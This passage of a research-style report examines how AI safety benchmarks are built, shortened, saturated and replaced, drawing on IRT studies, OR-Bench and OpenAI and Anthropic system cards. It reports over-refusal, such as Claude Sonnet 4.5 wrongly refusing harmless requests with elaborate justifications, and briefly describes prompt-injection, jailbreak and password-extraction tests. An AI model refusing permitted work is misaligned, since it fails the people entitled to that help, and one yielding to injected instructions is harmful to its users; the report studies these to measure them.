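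The number and meaning of the factors are less certain. One standard test kept only two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat "at least two" as the robust result. The factors also match differences in how the benchmarks were scored. Language models scored all four benchmarks in the refusal group and none of the others, and AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two scored by searching for fixed phrases. Desai and colleagues found that whether two benchmarks both used a language-model judge was a better predictor of how similarly they ranked models than whether they tested the same concept. So the apparent contextual harm trait may come partly from phrase-matching. That explanation works less well for the negative correlations with OR-Bench-Hard, since the same kind of judge scored both sides of those correlations.

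Even a single benchmark can measure more than one trait. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined HELM Safety's results for 81 language models on HarmBench. A statistical model with three traits predicted held-out responses clearly better than the best one-trait model. The three traits corresponded to direct harmful requests, harmful requests embedded in a longer scenario, and requests to reproduce copyrighted text. The copyright items, a quarter of the benchmark, differed most from the rest. Stewart and colleagues think this is probably because reproducing a text depends mostly on what a model memorised in training rather than on whether it classifies the request as harmful.

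Spagliardi and colleagues had fitted a single-trait model to HarmBench results from the same leaderboard and recovered the ranking almost perfectly. A statistical model can evidently get the ranking right and still misrepresent what the benchmark measures. Spagliardi and colleagues list among their limitations that safety may be more than one trait.

### How few items are enough to rank models

An adaptive test starts from a mid-range estimate of the model's ability and updates that estimate after every response. The next item is usually harder after a safe response and easier after an unsafe one, so each model gets its own set of items.

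On AIR-Bench 2024, six items chosen by an adaptive test reproduced the ranking from all 5,694 items with an average correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. Spagliardi and colleagues explain that a few of the benchmark's items have very high discrimination, while a great many have little. The adaptive test selects those few items first. A larger random sample includes some of them by chance, and with 38 items the correlations were 0.94 for the adaptive test and 0.93 for random selection.

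The group computed each correlation over the ten models it had held out from calibration, then averaged the results over at least 70 random splits. With ten models, the one in first place can drop to fourth and the correlation is still 0.93. A correlation of 0.91 is therefore good enough for sorting models into rough groups, but a buyer choosing between the two safest models needs a more accurate ranking.

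The six items also differ from model to model, so two models may be tested on different kinds of risk. Testing one item from each of AIR-Bench's risk categories would take 314 items. Since 38 random items already rank the models at 0.93, these 314 would probably rank them at least as well, and the test would be 94% shorter than the full benchmark. One response is very little evidence about a category, but cutting the test from 314 items to six would save only 308 responses per model and leave nearly all of the categories untested.

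Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each factor. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and tested them on the rest, repeating this over 20 random splits. For comparison, they drew random sets of 25 with the same number of items from each benchmark and converted the results to full scores in the same way. The table shows the root mean square error in predicting the full score and the correlation with the full ranking.

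| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Scores estimated from the chosen items for refusal strictness differ from the full score by 4.7 percentage points, compared with 6.2 for random items. The improvement is modest, and for contextual harm there is hardly any. An error of 4.7 points is large for someone who wants to estimate a model's score rather than rank models. If a model fails 5% of the full set, the error is about as big as the failure rate, though errors are probably smaller for models near the ceiling.

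The advantage of adaptive over random item selection shrinks quickly as tests get longer. On HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, ten adaptive items gave 18–34% less error than ten random ones. At 25 items the advantage was 4–21%, and at 50 items random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The advantage lasted longest for the average of all eight, where 25 adaptive items were about as accurate as 55 random ones. Beyond 100 items, the two methods were hard to tell apart there too.

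Spagliardi and colleagues found that random items did as well as adaptive ones on HarmBench at every test size that mattered, and much better on SafetyBench once the test was long enough. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items gave a correlation of 0.90, while the adaptive test had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. A shortage of models may explain the adaptive test's poor results. With ten of the 29 models held out, the group had 19 from which to estimate the difficulty and discrimination of 11,435 items.

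An evaluator who can run only 50 or 100 items often loses little ranking accuracy by drawing them at random. Random sampling also helps evaluators who care about risk, because the failure rate on a random sample is an unbiased estimate of the failure rate on the full benchmark and needs no calibration.

Research on capability benchmarks has produced similar findings. In *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025) measured how far apart two models must score on a full benchmark for a short test to rank them correctly at least 80% of the time. No method of choosing ten items met that standard for models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Ranking similar models reliably often took as many as 250 items, and at that length random sampling was competitive with the other methods. With 25 items, 51% of comparisons between 8-billion-parameter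 models were unlikely to hold on the full benchmark. A rank correlation across a varied group of models hides this problem because most pairs are far apart and easy to rank.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues report, however, that 40-item tests could distinguish 99.5% of all pairs of models on at least one of the eight benchmarks. A pair counts if the tests distinguish it on any of the eight, which is easier than ordering the two models correctly on a particular benchmark.

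### How much depends on the models used for calibration

Before fitting any item response model, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of the 5,255 items (less than 4%), consisting of those on which every model scored the same and a few that went unanswered. With so many models, an item can easily pass this filter because a single model scored differently from the rest. An item that 190 of 192 models fail would stay in the data, but it carries little information about most models, so a method that picks 25 items is unlikely to choose it. Shared failures are mostly lost at this selection step.

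The share of items that every model answers the same way can be larger elsewhere. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, dropped 1,685 items, or 8%, from a collection of multiple-choice benchmarks because every generative model gave the same answer. Many of the dropped items were safety questions. These benchmarks mostly test whether a model can pick the better of several answers, so they are only roughly comparable to safety benchmarks. Land and Bikel separately analysed the items that every model got wrong, because unanimous disagreement with the answer key may mean that the key is wrong. Safety evaluators could do the same, since a list of the items that every model fails would expose both bad items and dangers common to all the models.

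High estimated discrimination is also partly luck. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues randomly split their models into two halves, picked the 25 most discriminating items using one half, and checked them on the other. With an ordinary fit, those items kept only 28% of their discrimination on AdvBench and 38% on HarmBench. If an item happens to divide a group of models perfectly, its estimated discrimination grows without limit, so the top 25 out of several hundred will include many such items.

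Regularization adds a prior assumption that pulls extreme estimates back towards ordinary values. Even with it, the top items kept only 68% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench when measured on a new group of similar models.

Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on which models are tested. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models and found 13 HarmBench items that the two companies' models passed at different rates even when they had the same estimated overall ability. Calibrating those items on a group with more models from one of the two companies would presumably change their estimated difficulty. When Stewart and colleagues matched models separately on each of the three traits, only one such item remained, so much of the effect may come from combining several traits into one score.

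Both safety studies held out models at random, so the test models resembled the calibration models, but a newly released model may not. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025) compared 11 ways of predicting full scores from a few items on 19 benchmarks, and reports that accuracy falls markedly for models stronger than those used in calibration. One cause, according to Hofmann and colleagues, is that items no calibration model passed all get the same maximum difficulty, so an adaptive test of a stronger model soon reaches many items that it cannot distinguish by difficulty. They advise updating the item response model regularly, which requires running the full benchmark on new models from time to time and so offsets part of the saving from using fewer items.

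### Large gaps between models that rarely fail

On Anthropic Red Team, a set of 1,000 attack dialogues written by people, 67 of the 77 models scored above 0.95. The item response model still gave those 67 models θ values from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues present this as extra resolution, and point out that models scoring 0.957 and 0.999 can differ by nearly five units of θ. That difference is very large, because the fitting procedure starts by assuming that most models lie between −2 and 2.

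A score of 0.957 means 43 failures per thousand of these items, and a score of 0.999 means 1 per thousand. This important difference is clear without estimating θ. The raw scores look alike mainly because people read them as success rates.

θ magnifies differences between scores that are close to perfect. Suppose, for simplicity, that every item had a discrimination of 1 and the same difficulty. A model that went from 50 failures per thousand to 46 would gain 0.09 units of θ. A model that went from 5 failures to 1 would gain 1.61 units, about 18 times as much, although both changes prevent four failures per thousand. Someone who wants to know which model has the more thorough safety training might prefer θ, since going from 5 failures to 1 is probably harder. But both improvements prevent the same amount of harm if the failures are equally severe.

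Estimates in this range also depend on very few responses. A model with a true rate of 3 failures per thousand would show at most one failure in about 20% of runs and at least five in about 18%, purely by chance. In the simplified example, this variation alone is enough to move θ by 1.6 units or more. A judge that wrongly flags even a few safe responses per thousand would have the same effect.

The scores also don't distinguish severe failures from mild ones. Spagliardi and colleagues counted a response as safe only if the judge put it in the safest category, and they acknowledge that this discards information about severity. Any of the 43 failures could be detailed help with a crime or a reply that was slightly too forthcoming.

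### Agreement with the full benchmark, and the case for short tests

Both studies check short tests only against the full benchmark, and neither compares scores with how models behaved after release. If a benchmark leaves out a kind of harm, a short test drawn from it will too, even if both rank the models identically.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that reproducing a benchmark with fewer items is not evidence that the benchmark predicts how safely a model will behave in use, and that the chosen items may reveal little about future models. They add that consequential safety claims based on benchmark scores need evidence that the scores predict something, and that safety evaluators have barely begun to gather it. Spagliardi and colleagues likewise decline to call their results a definitive assessment of safety benchmarking.

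The best argument for short tests is that they save money and time that can go to other tests. Spagliardi and colleagues suggest spending the savings on broader coverage, since a thorough safety evaluation usually takes several benchmarks. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues mention that short tests could be run repeatedly during training and could help small laboratories and independent auditors evaluate more models. If 50 items are enough to rank models on AIR-Bench, running the other 5,644 seems a poor use of an evaluator's budget when whole areas of use have no tests.

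How much this is worth depends on what a response costs. Spagliardi and colleagues paid about $100 to run 29 models on their two multiple-choice benchmarks, or roughly $3.50 per model for 12,708 questions. At that price, the cost of running items is unlikely to be what keeps coverage narrow. Writing and checking good items for a neglected kind of harm is likely to cost far more.

The argument is much stronger for tests that need human judges or that have a model work as an agent through a long task, because cutting those by 80% could save a lot of money. But the benchmarks in both studies consist of prompts with one scored response each, and Spagliardi and colleagues leave agents to future work. Calibrating the more expensive tests would also be harder, because someone would first have to run the full set of tasks on dozens of models.

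## What developers do when models pass nearly every test

As models improve, a benchmark can become saturated, meaning that the best models score too close together to tell apart reliably. Developers then usually write a harder one. Replacing an ability test this way loses little, but a safety suite that every model passes may still help estimate real-world risk, and replacing it changes what the published failure rates mean.

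### How common saturation is

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 text benchmarks. For each one they compared the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the uncertainty in the scores:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE, where SE = √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n)

saturation index = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two models' scores on a scale from 0 to 1, n is the number of items, and SE is the standard error of the difference. The index is 1 when the five best models tie and falls towards 0 as they spread out. The researchers call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of less than 0.6 standard errors, and very high when it is at least 0.9. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored at least 0.7, including 14 that scored at least 0.9.

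That count depends on an unusual choice in the formula. The ordinary standard error divides by n, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by √n so that a few enormous benchmarks don't dominate the results. On Math-500, which has 500 mathematics problems, the top five scores run from 98.2% to 99.2%. Dividing by √n treats the test as if it had about 22 items and gives an index of 0.92. The ordinary formula would give 0.14, which the researchers would call low. When they recalculated all 60 benchmarks with the ordinary formula, only 18% stayed in the same one of the five saturation bands, though their order barely changed. It is therefore fairly safe to say that Math-500 is more saturated than Humanity's Last Exam, but only loosely true that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

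Saturation was most consistently associated with a benchmark's age and size. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. This trend was not statistically significant by itself, but the association with age held in a joint analysis with other properties. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the saturation formula uses the standard error, which shrinks as items are added. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Multiple-choice and open-ended tests did not differ in saturation, and templated prompts made no clear difference. Keeping the test questions private made no clear difference either, but only four of the 60 benchmarks did so, which is too few to draw a conclusion.

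The index can also be as high for a test on which models are stuck as for one they have passed. The five best models on LiveBench, a regularly updated test of general ability, scored within about a point of each other at around 79%, and its index was 0.99. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation rather than saturation. A safety suite on which the best models all fail a fifth of the items would therefore look as saturated as one on which they all pass every item.

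Only one of the 60, AIR-Bench 2024, is mainly a safety benchmark, so the study is mostly evidence about tests of ability. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues counted TruthfulQA as a safety benchmark, and it had a moderate index of 0.55. The study also required leaderboard data, which AI companies' internal safety tests generally lack. The main record of those tests is the system cards that developers publish with their models.

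### OpenAI's harder sets

When OpenAI released its o1 model, it was already using a harder set of harmful requests, Challenging Refusals, alongside its standard set, as the blogger thezvi describes in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. In July 2025, OpenAI wrote in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* that the standard set had become "relatively saturated" and no longer gave a useful signal of incremental changes. It planned to stop publishing those scores and replace the set with Production Benchmarks, which draws on longer conversations.

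The card gives scores for ChatGPT agent on both sets. It also gives scores on the new set for o3, an earlier model that had performed about as well as ChatGPT agent on the old set. The table shows some of these scores as failure rates.

| Category | ChatGPT agent, standard set | ChatGPT agent, new set | o3, new set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.0% | 14.6% | 22.1% |
| Non-violent crime | 0.0% | 17.4% | 26.1% |
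| Violent crime | 0.0% | 6.7% | 16.2% |

The first two columns describe the same model, so the jump from 0% to 14.6% comes from the change of test. The harder set revealed a difference between two models that the old set could not separate, which is what OpenAI wanted.

OpenAI has since described the new set more carefully. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published in August, still called the conversations "representative of production data", so a reader could reasonably have taken a 15% failure rate as a forecast for ordinary use. By October, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* explained that the company had built new mental-health sets around cases its existing models handled poorly, and that error rates were not representative of average traffic. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the whole set as representative of *challenging examples* from production data and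 repeats the warning.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) repeats the warning and gives similar ones for tests of teenagers' safety, factual errors and deception in coding. In a few places OpenAI has tried to estimate real-world rates. For a test of gender bias in the ChatGPT agent card, it judged the prompts to be about ten times as challenging as normal traffic and divided the result by ten. A fixed divisor like this works only if the ratio is the same for every model, and training on hard cases could easily change it. The GPT-5.6 card instead gives forecasts of production rates alongside the hard-set results, such as 8.6 violations of the harassment policy per 100,000 turns.

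Models can soon pass nearly every item in the replacement sets too. OpenAI used to report results on two tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, such as an email. On the first, called Connectors, the share of attacks resisted rose from 65% for GPT-5.1 to 100% for GPT-5.5. On the second, Search and Function-Calling, it rose from 42% for GPT-5.1 to 91% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped both as saturated, although about one attack in eleven on the second test still succeeded against Sol.

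OpenAI now relies on attacks by GPT-Red, a model trained to find weaknesses in other models. It added those tests to the GPT-5.6 card in August, and a month later Astra resisted 99.99% of the attacks in one of them. OpenAI calls that test saturated too. But on 1,810 attacks curated by the security firm Gray Swan, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for Astra, down from 27.0% for Sol. These figures don't conflict, because the two tests use different attacks and count attempts differently. A saturated test shows that models can resist the attacks in that test, but other attacks may still work.

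### Anthropic's harder sets

Anthropic also reported near-perfect results on its single-message tests, both for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones, in its card for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The card also described an experimental replacement for these tests. The old suite had 6,000 handwritten prompts. For the new one, Anthropic generated 140,000 prompts, half harmful and half harmless, across 14 policy areas. It made the harmful requests less explicit and added elaborate justifications or academic framing to the harmless ones.

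The harder harmful requests lowered scores only slightly. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.5*, that model gave harmless responses to 99.78% of the old set. It scored 99.28% on the new one, and Opus 4.6 scored 99.18%. The difference between the two models was statistically significant because the test was so large, but Anthropic's reviewers saw no meaningful difference in safety when they examined the responses. Adding items can therefore separate models statistically again without revealing a difference that matters. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, published in July 2026, still reported high scores on single-message harmful requests.

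The harmless requests were a different story. The table shows how often each model wrongly refused them.

| Model | Old set | Harder set |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68% | 0.04% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.83% | 0.83% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26% | 6.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.09% | 8.50% |

Sonnet 4.5 went from best on the old test set to worst on the harder one. Anthropic found that it tended to treat a long, detailed justification as a sign of deceit, while Opus 4.6 focused on the request itself. For example, when a medical student preparing a presentation asked for common symptoms of chemical exposure, Sonnet declined to give diagnostic criteria and Opus answered. This weakness barely showed on the old set, which is a good argument for writing harder tests.

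Opus 4.6 did better on the "harder" set than on the old one. Anthropic says this is probably because the new set was only in English and left out questions about high-yield explosives, where the model was more cautious. Language explains only part of the drop in refusals, since the model refused 0.37% of the old set's English prompts.

Which model refuses fewer harmless requests in practice depends on how often people include elaborate justifications. If the old set's English prompts represent plain requests and the new set represents requests with elaborate justifications, Sonnet refuses less often overall when the elaborate kind makes up less than about 4% of requests. Above that share, Opus 4.6 refuses less often. The card doesn't give the real share, so readers can't tell from either column which model would refuse less in practice.

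### When each company tested the other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and published the results alongside those for four of its own models. It said that it keeps making its tests harder and moves on from any that models pass perfectly. The results therefore show what models do in settings designed to be difficult, and OpenAI warned against reading them as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour. Anthropic similarly said, in a passage quoted in VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks*, that it was looking for the most concerning actions a model might try, rather than estimating how likely the opportunity was to arise.

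The way a test was built can affect a comparison between companies' models. One OpenAI test checks whether a model sticks to an operator's instructions when a user pushes against them. Human testers had found the user's messages by attacking particular OpenAI models, and OpenAI replayed them to Claude. Both Claude models outscored o3. OpenAI said it had expected this, because the messages targeted its own models' weaknesses and Claude might have others that the test didn't probe. Claude also did well on other tests of the same skill, so its lead may well be real, but the size of its lead on this test is weak evidence of how much better it is.

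OpenAI kept at least one test that models passed. It published results for Password Protection, in which a user tries to extract a secret from the model's instructions, even though o3 and both Claude models had perfect scores.

### The case for keeping passed tests

Popham and Husek's argument for keeping questions that everyone passes also applies to a test like Password Protection. A perfect score is good news for an operator who needs a model to keep a password secret, and the operator would want to know if the next model's score dropped to 95%.

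New models sometimes get worse at things their predecessors could do. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI reported how often models refused high-stakes financial tasks such as making account transfers. The o3 version of its earlier Operator agent refused 98% of the time, and ChatGPT agent refused 89% of the time. If OpenAI had retired the test after the 98% result, readers would not have seen the failure rate rise from 2% to 11%. Early in the training of Opus 4.6, Anthropic noticed that the model was refusing too many harmless prompts of the kind in its old, saturated test set. Anthropic traced the over-refusals to prompts with images and reduced them in later training.

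OpenAI keeps some test items that its models have already passed to catch declines like these. Before releasing Astra, it retested the model and its safeguards on previously known jailbreaks and found no material regressions.

Akhtar and colleagues call saturation neutral and consider it a problem only if it doesn't reflect mastery of the task. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) likewise conclude that saturation doesn't prove a benchmark invalid, though it weakens inferences from small differences in score.

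There are two serious objections to relying on passed tests. First, a clean pass may be weak evidence. A model with no failures on 400 randomly chosen requests could still have a failure rate of up to about 0.75%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, it would fail 7,500 times over a million similar requests. An acceptance test therefore needs many items, even though the model will pass almost all of them. Second, a developer may have trained the model on the test prompts or close copies. The model can then pass the old items while failing new ones of the same kind, so the developer needs to hold some items back and write new ones from time to time.

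Despite both objections, developers can use the old and new suites together. The new suite's harder items are better for finding weaknesses, while the old items are better for checking that the model hasn't regressed. Running both takes few resources for single-message tests, but more for long agent tasks.

### What replacement does to a trend line

Changing the test items can make published failure rates rise even when models have improved. OpenAI's published failure rate for sexual content involving minors was near 0% for o3 on the standard set and 14.6% for ChatGPT agent on a new set. On the new set alone, the rate fell from 22.1% for o3 to 14.6% for ChatGPT agent. New items can also lower a rate, as when Opus 4.6's rate of wrongful refusals dropped from 0.68% to 0.04%.

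New items can also exaggerate progress if they come from older models' failures. If an older and a newer model each fail 5% of all requests, but not the same 5%, then on a test built from the older model's failures, the older model will fail nearly everything and the newer one about 5%, although neither is safer overall. OpenAI's current jailbreak test has this design, with prompts that attacking models wrote to break earlier GPT models. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% of the high-risk biology prompts, and Astra refused 97.3%. OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected and don't represent real traffic.

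Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. This helps rule out memorised attacks, but the selection effect remains because the attackers were targeting earlier models. Much of the improvement is probably real, since Astra also did better against attackers that adapt to its replies, but the rise from 5.8% to 97.3% can't show how much.

Other changes make scores harder to compare across cards in less visible ways. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI merged its hate and harassment categories. In the Astra card, it changed the main measure from whether the output was disallowed to whether the response and actions were. OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with new ones. The commentary *GPT-5.6 The System Card* complains that many measurements no longer match those in past cards. Even a model that appears in two cards may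 not reliably link their scores, because OpenAI scores the latest version of each older model, and that version may have changed between cards.

To keep results comparable over time, a developer would have to keep an unchanged copy of the old suite, run it on every new model, and publish the number of failures and items. When it introduced a new suite, it would run the old and new models on both. It would also save the responses so that it could rescore them after changing the judge or the policy, and disclose which models' failures it used to find the new items.

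Even then, the developer may be unable to join the two series. Economists can link an old price index to a new one through a month in which they priced both baskets of goods. But no conversion factor turns a failure rate of 0% into 14.6%, so once a model has stopped failing the old suite, the developer has to show two separate lines. Starting the new suite while models still fail some of the old items would give a better link.

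OpenAI already does some of this. It published both sets for ChatGPT agent, and after updating some of its alignment tests in September 2026, it reran Astra on the new versions. It still reports older versions of HealthBench, a test of health advice, although it recommends a newer one called HealthBench Professional. On the newer version, GPT-6 Sol scored 60.8, slightly above GPT-5.6 Sol's 60.5. On the original, GPT-6 Sol scored 53.2, down from GPT-5.6 Sol's 57.0. The drop coincided with much shorter answers, and readers would have missed it if OpenAI had published only the version it recommends.

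## Experiments on how the choice of items changes rankings

Suppose two models are tested on the same 1,000 prompts and each independently fails 100. If a suite contains only the 100 prompts that the first model failed, the first model will fail 100% of the suite and the second about 10%. A suite made from the second model's failures would reverse the scores. The jailbreak prompts that OpenAI collected by attacking its older models are biased against those models in the same way.

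The example is extreme in two ways. Real models share weaknesses, and if 60 of the 100 failures were shared, the second model would score 60%. The example also assumes that the first model would fail the same prompts on a rerun. If it instead failed each prompt at random one time in ten, it would score about 10% on the rerun, and the two models' scores would be similar.

Changing the test items can change a ranking in three ways. With few prompts, chance can swap two models with similar scores, and a larger sample drawn in the same way would usually correct the error. Prompts selected because one model failed on them put that model at a disadvantage, which goes away if a different model is used to select them. New prompts may also test something different, such as elaborate jailbreaks instead of plain requests. In that case, the new order should remain both with a larger sample and with a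 different model used for selection.

### Filtering a test with one model

By 2021, language models were passing the standard tests of reading and reasoning, and researchers had begun to make harder tests by keeping only the examples that were difficult for a chosen model. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) examined how this adversarial filtering affects model rankings. The team took 18 models, all tiny by current standards, and four datasets. Two datasets test whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, and two contain multiple-choice questions that need common sense. The team used each model in turn as the filter, then ranked all 18 on the remaining examples.

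The filtering algorithm, AFLite, trains many simple classifiers on the filtering model's internal representations of the examples. It discards examples that enough of the classifiers label correctly, and repeats this until few easy examples are left. On MNLI, one of the sentence-pair datasets, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%. Random guessing would score about 33%.

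The models' ranking changed depending on which model filtered the test. A model almost always fell several places on a test it had filtered itself, and never rose. Noise would have moved some models up, so this is good evidence of bias against the filtering model. The models that took the tests were trained separately from the copies used for filtering, so the disadvantage carried over between models that shared only their initial training.

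Much of the other reshuffling may be noise, as Phang and colleagues acknowledge. After the strongest filters, all 18 models scored between about 35% and 45% on the sentence-pair tests, so models next to each other in the ranking were about 0.6 points apart on average. If 500 examples remained, each score would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. On the common-sense datasets, where most scores stayed well above chance, stronger models still tended to rank higher, though the exact order varied.

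Filtering also changed what the tests measured. Five people had labelled each sentence pair, and they agreed less about the examples that stronger filters kept. Some of those examples may be hard, but others may be ambiguous or mislabelled. Safety suites probably have a similar problem, because the prompts that separate models or that models fail are likely to include many on which reasonable people disagree about the right response.

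These experiments used models that classify text or choose an answer, not chatbots, and each filter was a single model. Phang and colleagues suggested that filtering with several different models might reduce the bias against any one of them.

### The models behind OR-Bench-Hard

*OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024), a later safety benchmark, used several models to filter its prompts. It measures how often models refuse harmless requests that look harmful. The team had a language model write harmful prompts and rewrite each one into five harmless look-alikes. Three other models voted on which of these were safe, leaving 80,000 prompts. For the hard subset, the team kept prompts that at least three large, recent models had refused, and drew about 1,000 of them at random. The paper's examples of these models are GPT-3.5 Turbo (the 0125 version), Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Opus,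 Qwen 1.5 72B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

Cui and colleagues published results on both sets for 20 models. The table lists seven of these models, where rank 1 is the model that refused most.

| Model | Named as a filter | Refusals, full set | Rank | Refusals, hard set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | No | 52.9% | 1 | 99.8% | 1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (0301) | No | 34.7% | 2 | 57.4% | 9 |
| Llama 2 7B | No | 16.5% | 5 | 87.4% | 7 |
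| Llama 2 70B | Yes | 13.9% | 7 | 96.0% | 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 9.0% | 8 | 91.0% | 5 (tied) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No | 5.2% | 11 | 9.7% | 19 (tied) |
| Llama 3 70B | Yes | 2.2% | 17 | 37.7% | 14 |

The older GPT-3.5 refused nearly four times as often as Claude 3 Opus on the full set, but Opus refused far more often on the hard set. With about 1,000 prompts, the standard error is at most 1.6 percentage points, so noise cannot explain the reversal. The team also scored the two sets differently, searching for fixed phrases on the full set and using GPT-4 as a judge on the hard set, but the two methods differed by at most 5.5 points when the team compared them on samples.

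Bias against the filtering models seems to explain part of the change in rankings. All five named filters with results on both sets moved towards the top of the refusal ranking, compared with six of the other 15 models. Llama 2 70B refused the least of the three Llama 2 models on the full set and the most on the hard set, and it was the only one of the three named as a filter. Cui and colleagues suspect that the way the hard set was built caused this reversal.

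The rule also favours models with unusual weaknesses. A harmless prompt that only one or two of the filtering models refuse never enters the hard set, however often people might ask it. Gemini 1.0 Pro refused 53.6% of the harmless prompts about sex in the full set, but no more than 6.8% in any other category. On the hard set it refused only 15.1% of the prompts about sex, probably because most of the ones it refused in the full set were refused by too few other models to be included.

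Gemini's rank also depends on how much weight each category gets. If all ten categories in the full set count equally, its refusal rate is 8.3% and it ranks 9th. If the sexual category is left out, its refusal rate is 3.2% and it ranks 14th. The shift comes entirely from a decision about what to measure, without any filtering.

Despite these shifts, the rank correlation between the two sets is 0.86 over the 20 models, and the order within each company's model family mostly held. Refusal rates changed much more than rankings, with Opus's rate rising tenfold on the hard set and the older GPT-3.5's rising by two thirds. Cui and colleagues call the hard-set results "amplified" and recommend the full set as a better guide to normal use. Even the full set consists of prompts written to provoke refusals, because natural prompts drawn at random produced very few refusals.

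### How a few data points can decide first place

When two models are nearly tied, a few results can decide which one ranks first. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest number of votes whose removal would change the top of a leaderboard. Their main case was Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The site gives each model a strength θ and estimates the chance that model i beats model j as σ(θᵢ − θⱼ), where σ is the logistic function also used in item response theory.

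The researchers estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes, and recalculated the ranking exactly. Removing two of 57,477 votes moved one version of GPT-4 from second place to first. In both votes, it had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd or 45th, and such upsets have a large effect on θ.

This is a worst case, since someone removing two votes at random would have about a one in 1.7 billion chance of picking that pair. The experiment removed votes rather than prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about choosing items. It does show how little the difference between first and second place can mean. Similarly, in professional basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

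If one model fails 20 of the 400 items in a safety suite and another fails 23, removing four items that only the second model fails reverses their order. Those four items are 1% of the suite, and an evaluator could easily remove that many while cleaning up doubtful prompts.

First place on MT-Bench, a set of 80 conversation tasks, was much more stable. Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 human votes to change it. They think this is probably because experts judged carefully designed questions. Another reason may be that the data covered only six models, which makes a wide gap at the top more likely. Huang and colleagues recommend filtering out uninformative prompts to make leaderboards more robust. This would help rank models but not estimate risk.

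### Making separation a target

Some test builders treat separation between models as a measure of a benchmark's quality. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, built Arena-Hard from 200,000 prompts that people had typed into Chatbot Arena. GPT-4 Turbo gave each prompt one point for each of seven qualities it had, such as being specific or requiring expert knowledge. They dropped prompts with fewer than six points and topics with a low average score, then drew two prompts from each of 250 topics.

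The Arena-Hard paper judges its finished benchmark by separability, the share of model pairs whose 95% confidence intervals don't overlap, though the prompts were not chosen directly by how far apart models scored. Arena-Hard separated 87.4% of pairs among 20 leading models, compared with 22.6% for MT-Bench.

In this case, selection improved the ranking. The team applied the same method to WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and compared 250 selected prompts with 250 random ones. The ranking from the selected prompts had a correlation of 0.92 with Chatbot Arena's ranking from human votes, compared with only 0.46 for the random prompts. A random sample of real use therefore does not always give the more realistic ranking.

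Noise is unlikely to be the main reason the random prompts did so badly, because they still separated 75.6% of model pairs with confidence. The judge may be part of the reason, since people voted in the Arena but GPT-4 Turbo judged the answers to the WildChat prompts. When a question is easy and both answers are good, an AI judge may choose between them based on style. Even on Arena-Hard, telling Llama 3.1 70B to answer in more detail raised its score from 44.5 to 53.5, a gain that disappeared when the researchers corrected for style.

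The result also concerns which answers people prefer, and a more capable model will tend to win on many kinds of prompt. Item response studies of safety tests have found at least two traits, so in safety testing, the ranking of models on hard prompts may be a worse guide to their ranking on ordinary ones. Even an accurate preference ranking also doesn't measure how often a model fails.

AutoBencher builds separation into the selection itself. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024), in *AutoBencher*, had GPT-4 propose topics for tests of knowledge, mathematics and languages, write questions on them, and use the results to propose harder topics. The program then picked the topic with the highest value of

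novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability

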